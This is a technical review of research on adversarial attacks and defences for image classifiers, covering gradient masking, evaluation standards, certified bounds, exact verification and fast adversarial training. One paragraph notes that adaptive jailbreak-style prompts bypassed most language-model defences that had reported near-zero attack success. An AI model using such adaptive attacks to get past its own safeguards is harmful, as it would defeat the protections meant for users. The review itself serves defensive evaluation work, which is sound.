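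### Weak attacks, gradient-free attacks and logit pairing

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explained these failures in terms of the worst-case objective. Researchers want a low average worst-case loss, which the paper calls the adversarial risk, but known attacks give them only a substitute for it. Anyone who tries different defences and keeps those that score well is optimizing the substitute, and a defence can score well because it is hard for that attack to search, which the paper calls "obscurity to an adversary". One-step training had the same problem, but in this case the person choosing the defence does the optimizing, so the problem can arise even if training never uses an attack.

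They tested for it with attacks that need no gradients. In the rounding example, the gradient at 0.52 is 0, but if the network's output depends on the rounded pixel, its loss differs between 0.42 and 0.62, and the attacker can use the difference to choose which way to change the pixel. These attacks, adapted from gradient-free optimization, reduced the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero.

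Adversarial logit pairing showed that even PGD can be a weak attack. Kannan and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on PGD examples and penalised differences between the logits of each clean image and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised accuracy under white-box PGD attacks from 1.5% to 27.9%, the best result on ImageNet at the time. Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported that targeted white-box attacks under the same threat model reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.6%.

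Kannan and colleagues had used the recommended kind of attack, so using it does not by itself guarantee a reliable test. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around images and the path the attack took through it, and proposed such plots as a further check on new defences.

### The rules

Under the standard that came out of these cases, a defence should come with a precise claim. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. Anyone can refute such a claim by producing images altered within that limit on which accuracy falls below 90%. They also argue that the threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the network. It should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does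 not make a defence more robust.

An adaptive attack has to come after the defence is complete. If the designers change the defence in response to the attack, they need a new adaptive attack, just as someone who tunes a model on test data needs fresh test data.

When a defence is tested with several attacks, an image should count as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Suppose attack A fools images 1 to 4 out of ten and attack B fools images 5 to 8. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so reporting only the most effective one gives 60%. But an attacker can choose a different attack for each image, which leaves 20%.

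Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients. Most match something that had already gone wrong in earlier work on adversarial training:

- One-step attacks do more damage than multi-step attacks, which suggests that the longer search gets stuck.
- Attacks without access to the network do more damage than white-box attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues had found on the one-step-trained Inception v3.
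- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed. Shaham and colleagues' test at ε = 0.7 had a similar fault.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, as happened with label leaking on ImageNet.

These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove robustness. Athalye and colleagues warned that the checks may miss some cases.

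Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into general guidance in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The group, which included Goodfellow, Kurakin, Papernot and Mądry, brought together people who had mostly broken defences and people who had proposed them. They kept the document in a public repository with an open author list, so that it could change as attacks did. They wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect", and attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing.

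Defences kept failing despite the guidance. By 2020, the rules had made it customary to test a defence with an adaptive attack, but the people running the attack were usually those who had proposed the defence and hoped the attack would fail. When other researchers re-examined a group of recent defences that year and designed a new attack for each, they found that most added no robustness, with accuracy falling to that of the baseline model.

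### A standard attack and a leaderboard

AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, removes much of that discretion. It runs a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning for each defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss built from differences between logits. The third searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. In a large comparison, almost all the defences had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their original publications had reported.

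RobustBench is a public leaderboard that lists each image classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy known from any attack. The two numbers hardly differ for many adversarially trained networks. One CIFAR-10 network has 66.11% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.10% when the results of an additional attack are included, a difference of one image in 10,000.

Designers who rely on a fixed test can end up with defences that happen to confuse AutoAttack, which is the problem Uesato and colleagues described. The leaderboard therefore accepts lower scores from adaptive attacks. One network's score fell from 72.08% to 68.94% when an evaluator combined self-adjusting PGD with BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues had introduced in 2018. The maintainers also restrict entries to networks that generally have nonzero gradients, make no random choices when classifying and run no optimization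 loop. These conditions exclude the most obvious sources of all three kinds of obfuscated gradient and make the scores more reliable. However, the leaderboard provides little information about defences of other designs, which still need a purpose-built attack.

The dispute over how to test defences has returned with language models. Defences for these models are meant to block text written to make a model ignore its instructions or restrictions, and their designers often test them on fixed collections of known attack prompts. In work from 2025, attackers who adapted their prompts to each defence got past most of the defences they tried, including several with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Evaluation is also harder for text than for images. Text has no agreed counterpart to the ℓ∞ ball, so it is less clear which attacks a defence should resist, and gradient methods work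 less well on words than on pixel values.

### What would settle a claim?

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. A file of altered images can be enough to show that a defence fails, and anyone can check this by running the network on the images. Testing with attacks can never prove that a defence is robust. A mathematical proof could do so for a stated norm and budget, but only for the images and perturbations it covers.

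Without a proof, the best evidence that a defence works is a record of failed attacks by people with a reason to break it. The record counts for more if the parameters are public, the claim is exact, and the attackers have designed their methods for that network and tried different losses, many restarts and gradient-free search. Competitions supply some of this evidence. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes one in which attackers saw only the classifier's final decision and had to fool many different defences with few queries. These attackers had less access than those in the white-box challenges, so a defence's success against them would not support a white-box claim.

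The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has an unusually strong record by these standards. From December 2017, outsiders had its parameters, knew exactly what it was supposed to withstand, and had a public leaderboard to compete on. By August 2018, they had found adversarial examples for 233 more test images than the organizers had found in their first PGD run.

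## Does projected gradient descent find the worst case?

Outside researchers who attacked the PGD-trained networks could lower the measured accuracy but could not establish how much further it might fall. Under the saddle-point formulation, a network should withstand every perturbation in the allowed set S. PGD returns a single perturbation from S, and the loss there is only a lower bound on the highest loss. Based on their study of the loss landscape, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Other researchers thought that only a proof could guarantee protection against every perturbation in S, and in late 2017 and early 2018 they published ways to train small networks that have such a proof.

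### The case for accepting only a proof

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue that minimizing a lower bound on the worst-case loss is risky in itself. Training adjusts the parameters to make the attack's loss small, and that loss is misleadingly small wherever the attack fails. Suppose the highest loss in the ball is 1.0 on network 1, where the attack finds 0.9, and 2.0 on network 2, where the attack finds only 0.3. Training on the attack's loss favours network 2, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

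Suppose a calculation gives a proven upper bound on the loss, 1.3 for network 1 and 4 for network 2. Minimizing this bound favours network 1. If the bound for network 1 had been a loose 5, training would have passed over a good network, but the bound on the loss of the chosen network would still have been valid. One-step adversarial training had already failed in the way this argument predicts. PGD is less prone to this failure, but it can also miss the maximum.

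Wong and Kolter (2017) argue in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that fooling a classifier just once can be extremely harmful, so attackers win any contest in which each defence lasts only until the next attack. There is also little hope of a perfect attack. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with rectified linear units. No known fast algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most experts doubt that one exists.

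### Upper bounds from convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter consider the set of all outputs a network can produce for inputs in the ball around an image. This set has a complicated shape, and they enclose it in a larger convex set. If no point in the larger set gives a wrong label the highest logit, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

The complications come from the rectified linear units, each of which outputs max(0, a) for an input a. Suppose the allowed perturbations can move a anywhere between −1 and 1. The relaxation lets the output z be any value that is at least 0, at least a, and at most (a + 1)/2, which is the line joining the unit's outputs at a = −1 and a = 1. At a = 0 the real unit outputs 0, but the relaxed one can output anything from 0 to 0.5. If a can move only between 0.4 and 0.6, the unit is linear there and the relaxation is exact.

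The extra freedom can prevent a proof. Suppose two units with outputs z₁ and z₂ receive the same input, and the correct label leads the wrong one by 0.3 − z₁ + z₂. In the real network, z₁ and z₂ are equal, so the lead is always 0.3 and no adversarial example exists. In the relaxed network, z₁ can be 0.5 while z₂ is 0, which makes the lead −0.2, so the method can't certify the image. If the constant were 0.7 instead of 0.3, the smallest relaxed lead would be 0.2 and the proof would succeed.

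Finding the smallest lead in the relaxed network is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one for each image and wrong label would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, a companion problem whose every permitted solution gives a bound on the original. They show that the dual has almost the same form as the back-propagation network, so one backward pass yields a bound. The same calculation, done layer by layer, gives the range of each unit's input. Because every step is differentiable, training can minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

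Raghunathan and colleagues derive an upper bound in another way, for networks with one hidden layer. They use the fact that a function cannot rise by more than ε times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries anywhere in the ball, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the image. In the earlier one-pixel example, with loss δ − 1.25δ² and ε = 1, the steepest slope anywhere is 3.5, so the loss can't rise by more than 3.5. The true maximum is 0.2, so this bound is valid but very loose. FGSM reaches −0.25.

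Even this steepest gradient is hard to find for a network. Raghunathan and colleagues bound its size with a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that standard software can solve. The program depends only on the network's weights, so one solution for each pair of labels works for every image. They train with the program's dual, which gives a valid certificate at every training step.

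The table gives error rates from both papers, all for ℓ∞ perturbations. The last column is the share of test images for which the method could not rule out a mistake. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing, and SVHN contains images of house numbers.

| Dataset and training | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
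| MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues | 0.1 | 4.2% | about 15% | 35% |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.01 | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, Wong and Kolter | 0.01 | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

An upper limit also shows how much PGD could have missed. The true worst-case error of Wong and Kolter's MNIST network lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at most 171 of the 10,000 test digits. The gap is about 20 points on Raghunathan and colleagues' network. Much of the difference between the two papers' results comes from the architecture, since Wong and Kolter used a deeper convolutional network. When they trained a network with a single hidden layer, like Raghunathan and colleagues', its proven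 limit was 26% and its error under PGD was 22%.

### What the proofs cost

These bounds are useful only for networks trained to make them small. Raghunathan and colleagues applied each bound to a network trained for the other. The semidefinite bound on error was 93% for the network trained with the linear-programming bound, and the linear-programming bound was 99% for the network trained with the semidefinite bound. They also trained a network of the same shape on a mixture of clean and PGD examples. Its error under PGD was 11%, lower than that of either certified network, but the error bound they could certify for it was far higher. Later that year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced a tighter relaxation that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to it.

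Certified training also took much more computation than ordinary training, between 100 and 1,000 times as much for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, which took about five hours on one graphics processor. Their bound requires a pass through the network for every input value, 784 for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet photograph, and they called this infeasible for ImageNet. On Fashion-MNIST, certified training more than doubled the error on unperturbed images.

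The certified budgets were also small. The MNIST networks were certified only for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the SVHN budget of 0.01 is about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Requiring a proof in 2018 meant giving up the protection against changes of 0.3 that the PGD-trained MNIST network appeared to have.

### A guarantee for a distributional adversary

Sinha and colleagues changed the adversary so that gradient ascent could provably find the worst case. Their adversary can shift the whole data distribution up to a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average squared Euclidean distance that images must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a limit of 0.01, the adversary can move every image by 0.1, or one image in a hundred by 1. A guarantee against this adversary therefore also covers one that can move each image by at most 0.1.

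A limit of this kind is still hard to optimize over, so they replace it with a price γ. For each image x, the adversary looks for the x′ that gives

φ = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂² ].

If the slope of the loss doesn't change too quickly and γ is large enough, the cost term outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The bracket then has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches from any starting point.

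For the one-pixel loss δ² + 0.1δ, setting γ = 2 makes the bracket −δ² + 0.1δ, whose only peak is at δ = 0.05. Lowering γ to 1.05 moves the peak to δ = 1. With γ = 0.5 the bracket keeps rising as δ grows, so the guarantee no longer holds. A lower γ corresponds to a larger perturbation, so the method works only up to a certain budget.

The average loss under an adversary with budget ρ is guaranteed to be at most γρ plus the average of φ. For unseen images, the bound has an extra statistical term that shrinks as the training set grows. In the example with γ = 1.05, the image moves by 1, so ρ = 1 and φ = 0.05. The bound is 1.05 + 0.05 = 1.1, which equals the loss at δ = 1.

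The loss of a network with rectified linear units has kinks, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit. On MNIST they set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of a digit, or about 0.37. The bracket then had a single peak for 98% of the training digits. When they halved γ, it lacked a single peak for more than 10% of them. Their network kept at least 99% accuracy on clean digits. It did better than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples under PGD attacks with small budgets, but worse under attacks with large budgets. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, far less time than Wong and Kolter's method took.

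Sinha and colleagues reported robustness as curves and gave no certified error rate to compare with Wong and Kolter's 5.82%. The certificate they plotted also omits the statistical term, and they warned that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. The result is still direct evidence on PGD, because it identifies conditions, a smooth loss and a small budget, under which following the gradient finds the worst case. They acknowledged that at larger budgets their method is a heuristic like the others.

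### Exact answers for small networks

An upper bound leaves some images undecided, with neither an adversarial example nor a proof that none exists. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built a complete verifier, which settles every image given enough time. It gives each rectified linear unit a variable that must be 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. Letting them take fractional values gives a convex relaxation of the kind Wong and Kolter used.

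If n units could each be on or off, an exact search may have to cover 2ⁿ combinations. Earlier exact methods could take hours for one image on a network with a few hundred units. Raghunathan and colleagues describe an exact check of ten digits on a 72-unit version of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. At ε = 0.05 the network got six wrong, including four that it misclassified before any attack. A network this small is a poor guide to the full one, since Mądry and colleagues found that robustness depends on size.

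Tjeng and colleagues made the search manageable by first proving that most units cannot switch between active and inactive within the ball. They quickly calculated a rough range for each unit's input and refined only the ranges that included zero. On one MNIST network, the verifier took 3.5 seconds per digit on average, and no digit exceeded the time limit. When they calculated the ranges without using the limits of the ball, the average rose to 58 seconds.

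For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that none existed for the rest. This was the first exact figure of its kind. They had probably trained the classifier with Wong and Kolter's method, using the same layers. If so, the exact error lies between the two figures in the table above, with PGD missing adversarial examples for about 27 digits in 10,000 and the relaxation failing to certify about 144 robust ones.

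In that case PGD's estimate was closer to the true value than the proven bound was, although both were close. But training for a certificate probably also produces a network that PGD can search easily, so the gap may be larger for other networks. Tjeng and colleagues found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did for every training method they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including PGD training, so PGD does not always find the worst case.

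### Thresholds in the MNIST network

Gradient attacks may miss the worst case on the PGD-trained MNIST network, because its first layer applies thresholds to the pixels. A pixel below all of the thresholds has no effect on the output and a gradient of exactly 0.

Suppose the lowest threshold is 0.35 and a pixel starts at 0.2. With ε = 0.3 the adversary may raise it to 0.5, past the threshold, which could change the prediction. A gradient step taken at 0.2 leaves the pixel where it is, because the gradient there is 0 and so is its sign. PGD gets the pixel past the threshold only if the random start puts it above 0.35, which happens a quarter of the time. If 40 such pixels have to cross together, practically no random start will put them all above the threshold.

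This problem is limited at the ℓ∞ budget used in training, because no attack can raise black pixels to the threshold. The gradient-free Square Attack did only slightly better than PGD in the public challenge. Thresholds don't always defeat PGD. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build the trained network's features into other networks by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test digit.

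The ℓ2 results are more doubtful. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 can turn 20 black pixels white, which moves them far past any threshold. But the gradients at those pixels are 0, so PGD's gradient steps don't change them, and a random start that spreads the whole budget evenly changes each pixel by only 0.16. Mądry and colleagues therefore measured the good accuracy they reported at this budget with an attack that the thresholds could easily cause to fail.

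Attacks that don't use gradients avoid this problem. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested their own defence with score-based attacks, which use the network's output scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only its final label. They also ran gradient-based and transfer attacks under several norms, and designed a new attack for their model. They wrote that even on MNIST, every existing network could be fooled by changes that were small or made no sense to a person. That includes the PGD-trained network, and is hard to reconcile with that network's apparent strength under ℓ2 attacks.

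### Cross-entropy and classification error

Even a perfect search for the highest loss might miss a misclassified input, because the attack maximizes cross-entropy while the defender cares about wrong labels. The table shows the probabilities that a three-class network gives each label for two perturbations of one image, whose correct label is A.

| Perturbation | A (correct) | B | C | Predicted label | Cross-entropy |
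|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A | 0.92 |
| r₂ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | B | 0.80 |

If these are the only choices, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy picks r₁. The network classifies r₁ correctly, so the test counts the image as robust even though r₂ is an adversarial example. An attack that maximizes the lead of the best wrong label over the correct one would pick r₂. This can't happen with only two labels, because the network errs whenever the correct label's probability falls below one half, and lowering that probability is the same as raising the loss.

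Robey, Latorre and colleagues base a general objection on this mismatch in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). When the adversary maximizes the same cross-entropy that the trainer minimizes, adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Cross-entropy replaces the classification error because the error jumps between 0 and 1 and gives gradient methods no slope to follow. Robey and colleagues argue that this replacement removes every guarantee about the trained classifier's robustness, and that the two players must optimize different objectives. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument and describes the usual approach as fundamentally flawed.

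A worst-case loss below ln 2 still rules out any mistake, so the claim that no guarantee survives is too strong if taken literally. The objection applies to images with a higher worst-case loss, like the one in the table, and there are many of these on CIFAR-10.

Training can partly correct for the mismatch. If it raises A's probability at r₁ from 0.40 to 0.46, the loss there falls to 0.78 and the attack switches to r₂. But training may stall before this happens.

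In practice the effect on training seems modest. Robey and colleagues report that their method reaches about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, which suggests that the choice of loss was not the main obstacle. They do report a clear advantage in that their networks avoid robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training. As an attack, their method matched and sometimes beat the best existing ones.

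### Training with PGD and testing with PGD

An attack used in training can be much weaker than one used to measure robustness. It only needs to find an example with a high enough loss for the next update to be useful. Missing the maximum on one pass does limited harm if a later pass, from a new random start, finds it. A systematic failure, in which the network learns to mislead the attack, is more serious, and this happened with one-step training. Years of attacks with other losses and without gradients lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks only slightly, which is good evidence that they did not have a severe failure of this kind.

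A test of robustness has to support a claim about every perturbation in the ball. Restarts and different losses help PGD find more adversarial examples but don't limit how many it misses, as the failure of adversarial logit pairing showed. PGD can therefore be good enough to train a robust network but not to show how robust it is. Wong and Kolter's bound and the exact verifier can be applied after training to any network small enough, so they are useful even to someone who prefers PGD training.

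Complete verification of the PGD-trained networks at their full budgets, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, would settle the question for those networks. If it found adversarial examples for only a few more images than long PGD runs with many restarts, the practical case for trusting PGD would be strong. If it found them for hundreds more, the claim that PGD finds the worst case would fail, though the conjecture about first-order attacks could still hold if no gradient method could find them. The result would not cover other architectures, where the loss surface may be harder to search. For networks too large to verify, stronger attacks can raise the lower bound on the error and tighter relaxations can reduce the upper bound, but these can only narrow the dispute.

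## Is a multi-step attack needed during training?

PGD can miss the worst perturbation in the ball and still train a robust network, so a weaker attack that needs less computation might also work. Mądry and colleagues advised against trying one and recommended a large network and the strongest possible adversary. The adversary accounted for most of the computation. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a parameter update, so training against a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times as much as ordinary training. That is about 8 times for the seven steps they used on CIFAR-10 and 41 times for the 40 steps they used on MNIST.

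The main question is whether those extra steps produced the robustness. The 2015 papers had minimized the same worst-case loss with a single-step attack, and nobody had shown that their networks withstood a multi-step attack. If training with a one-step attack can produce a network that does, the 2017 results are due more to the objective and less to the multi-step solver, which takes more computation.

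### Small budgets and large ones

Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 gave no resistance to PGD. At smaller budgets, they considered FGSM a reasonable adversary to train against, because the loss is often close enough to linear over a small ball that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same point.

The one-pixel loss δ − 1.25δ², used earlier to explain gradient masking, behaves this way. With the earlier budget of 1, FGSM overshoots the peak at δ = 0.4. But the loss increases with δ up to that peak, so for any budget up to 0.4, FGSM moves the pixel to the point of highest loss within the budget.

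In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that, for an 18-layer residual network, all the training methods they compared did about equally well up to ε = 6 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 on SVHN. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8 is just outside that range.

### Reusing gradients

A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the parameters and the image, but PGD training uses only one of them each time. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used both to update the parameters and the perturbations at once. Their method repeats this m times on each batch, then carries the perturbations over as the starting point for the next batch. To keep the total number of updates the same, it divides the number of passes over the data by m, so 200 passes become 25 when m = 8.

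The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8, for a wide residual network like the one from 2017. The attack is 20-step PGD from ten starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

Free training matched seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time. The network changes after each of its eight steps, and each step has the full size ε, so free training does not really run an eight-step attack.

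The ImageNet results were less favourable to free training. At ε = 4, a 50-layer network had 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack after free training and 36.3% after training on two-step PGD, which took 3.46 times as long. Two-step training also gave higher clean accuracy, 64.1% against 60.2%. Shafahi and colleagues called this advantage slight and pointed out that a 152-layer network reached 36.0% under the same attack after free training. But the larger network took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one, so using it gave up more than half of the time saved.

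### One step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM and changed its starting point. Their attack moves every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, takes one step of 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the ball. With ε = 8 and a negative gradient, a pixel that starts at +3 moves to −7, and one that starts at −3 moves to −13 and is clipped to −8. A 2017 version of FGSM with a random start had used smaller steps and a more restricted start. When Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with the 2017 version, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 36 points, compared with 86.2% and 0.75 points for their own version.

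They also borrowed two general techniques for fast training. One raises the learning rate steadily and then lowers it, so training needs fewer passes over the data. The other does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. The table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, attacked with 50-step PGD from ten starts. All the rows use the fast-training techniques.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
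|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues described their method as just as effective as PGD training. Their best one-step result matches the 45.8% from 2017, but the 2017 figure came from a different network and a weaker test attack. In their own comparison, seven-step training scored 4.6 points higher.

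Most of the speedup came from the general techniques and the change of network. On their hardware, the original 2017 code would have taken almost 83 hours. With the new set-up, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and one-step training did so in 6.3 minutes. Their timings also fit the K + 1 rule. One pass over the data took 13 seconds for free training, 25 for one-step training and 105 for seven-step training, a ratio of about 1 : 2 : 8.

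Because one-step training had often produced networks that only appeared robust, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained the networks at ε = 0.3 but verified them at ε = 0.1, since verification at 0.3 would have taken too long. At 0.1, the verifier proved 96.8% of test digits robust for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

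On ImageNet at ε = 2, one-step training took 12 hours on four GPUs and reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD. Free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours, and its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In the table above, changing only the starting point or the step size makes the difference between 46% and 0%. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting. A network gains robustness normally for many passes over the data, then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a pass or two, even on the training images.

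The collapse does not show in the training loss, because accuracy under the one-step attack rises as it happens. Wong and colleagues detected it by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass through the data, and they stopped training when accuracy fell suddenly. This only partly fixed one-step training that starts from the clean image, which reached 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy. Stopping early ends training before the network has finished learning to classify clean images.

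Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. With a random start and the recommended step size, one-step training on CIFAR-10 worked up to ε = 9, compared with ε = 6 without it. At ε = 10, robust accuracy was 0%. Even with early stopping, this method reached only 22.2% robust accuracy at ε = 16, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM.

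### Gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM failed because its examples were too uniform, with every pixel changed by the maximum allowed amount. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD examples modified so that every pixel was also changed by the maximum. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for unmodified PGD, so a lack of variety can't be the cause.

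They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where the linear approximation is more accurate. Some pixels start too far on the opposite side to reach the ε limit in one step, which lowers the perturbation's average Euclidean length. For ε = 8 and a step of 10, the length is about the same as if every pixel moved by 7. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness reached 45.4% with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.6% from a random start and well above the 36.4% from a full step of 8.

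To track how well the approximation holds during training, they defined gradient alignment as the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. If the loss is linear across the ball, the alignment is 1. In the one-pixel example, the cosine can only be 1 or −1. With a budget of 0.4, the slope is positive almost everywhere, so the alignment is 1. With a budget of 1, the slope is negative at 30% of the points, so the alignment is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

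At ε = 8, FGSM training collapsed around the 23rd pass over the data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

This timing alone can't show that the loss of alignment causes the collapse, since a linear attack is bound to fail once the loss is no longer linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion provided better evidence by adding a penalty on misaligned gradients, called GradAlign, which kept FGSM training stable at budgets up to 32 and, in a separate test, for up to 200 passes over the data. They also traced the collapse of a four-filter network to one filter that had become a noise-amplifying edge detector. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in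 deep networks.

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it has to differentiate a gradient. FGSM training already takes twice as long as ordinary training, so the total is about six times as long, not much less than the eight times for seven-step PGD.

Later remedies required less computation. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size and trained networks on different portions. As they increased the step size, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. Their method takes smaller steps on those images and larger steps on the rest, with almost no extra computation.

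Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, prevented the collapse at ε = 8 by blanking out some pixels before computing the gradient. A fixed pattern for each image worked as well as a random one if it covered enough pixels, which is more evidence that randomness isn't what prevents the collapse. A vision transformer, which cuts the image into separate patches, trained stably on plain FGSM examples even at ε = 16, so the architecture matters too. The table compares several of these methods on the same 18-layer network at ε = 8.

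| Training | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| One step, random start | 45.4% | 41.0% |
| One step, GradAlign | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| One step, random mask | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| One step, best combination of tricks | 49.8% | 46.4% |

The best one-step method comes within two points of ten-step PGD under AutoAttack. A random start alone is seven points behind.

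### Was it label leaking?

Mądry and colleagues called the failure of FGSM training label leaking. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks had high accuracy under FGSM and none under a multi-step attack, the same pattern that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded after catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues thought catastrophic overfitting might explain the earlier failures.

Label leaking can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet networks of 2016 failed in the same way after training on an attack that didn't use the true label. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw one-step and multi-step perturbations diverge at the moment of collapse, and Tramèr and colleagues had found a similar divergence on one of those ImageNet networks. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore probably the onset of gradient masking.

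The accuracy on clean images suggests that some label leaking occurred in 2017. Mądry and colleagues reported poor clean accuracy after FGSM training at large ε, as one would expect from a network that relies on a pattern clean images don't have, whereas the collapsed network of Wong and colleagues still classified 85% of clean images correctly. Mądry and colleagues described only finished networks, so their figures don't show whether robustness appeared and then vanished. Repeating their training with a PGD check after each pass through the data, and counting leaked labels before and after any collapse, would answer the question.

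### Multi-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had failed to make an ImageNet network robust by training on multi-step examples. Xie, Wu and colleagues (*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, 2018) succeeded at ε = 16, the largest perturbation budget Kurakin and colleagues had tried. They trained only on adversarial images, each made with 30 PGD steps, which took about 31 times the computation of ordinary training. Training a 152-layer network took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors, or roughly 6,700 processor-hours. The one-step ImageNet runs of Wong and colleagues took about 49 processor-hours, though on different hardware and at a much smaller perturbation budget.

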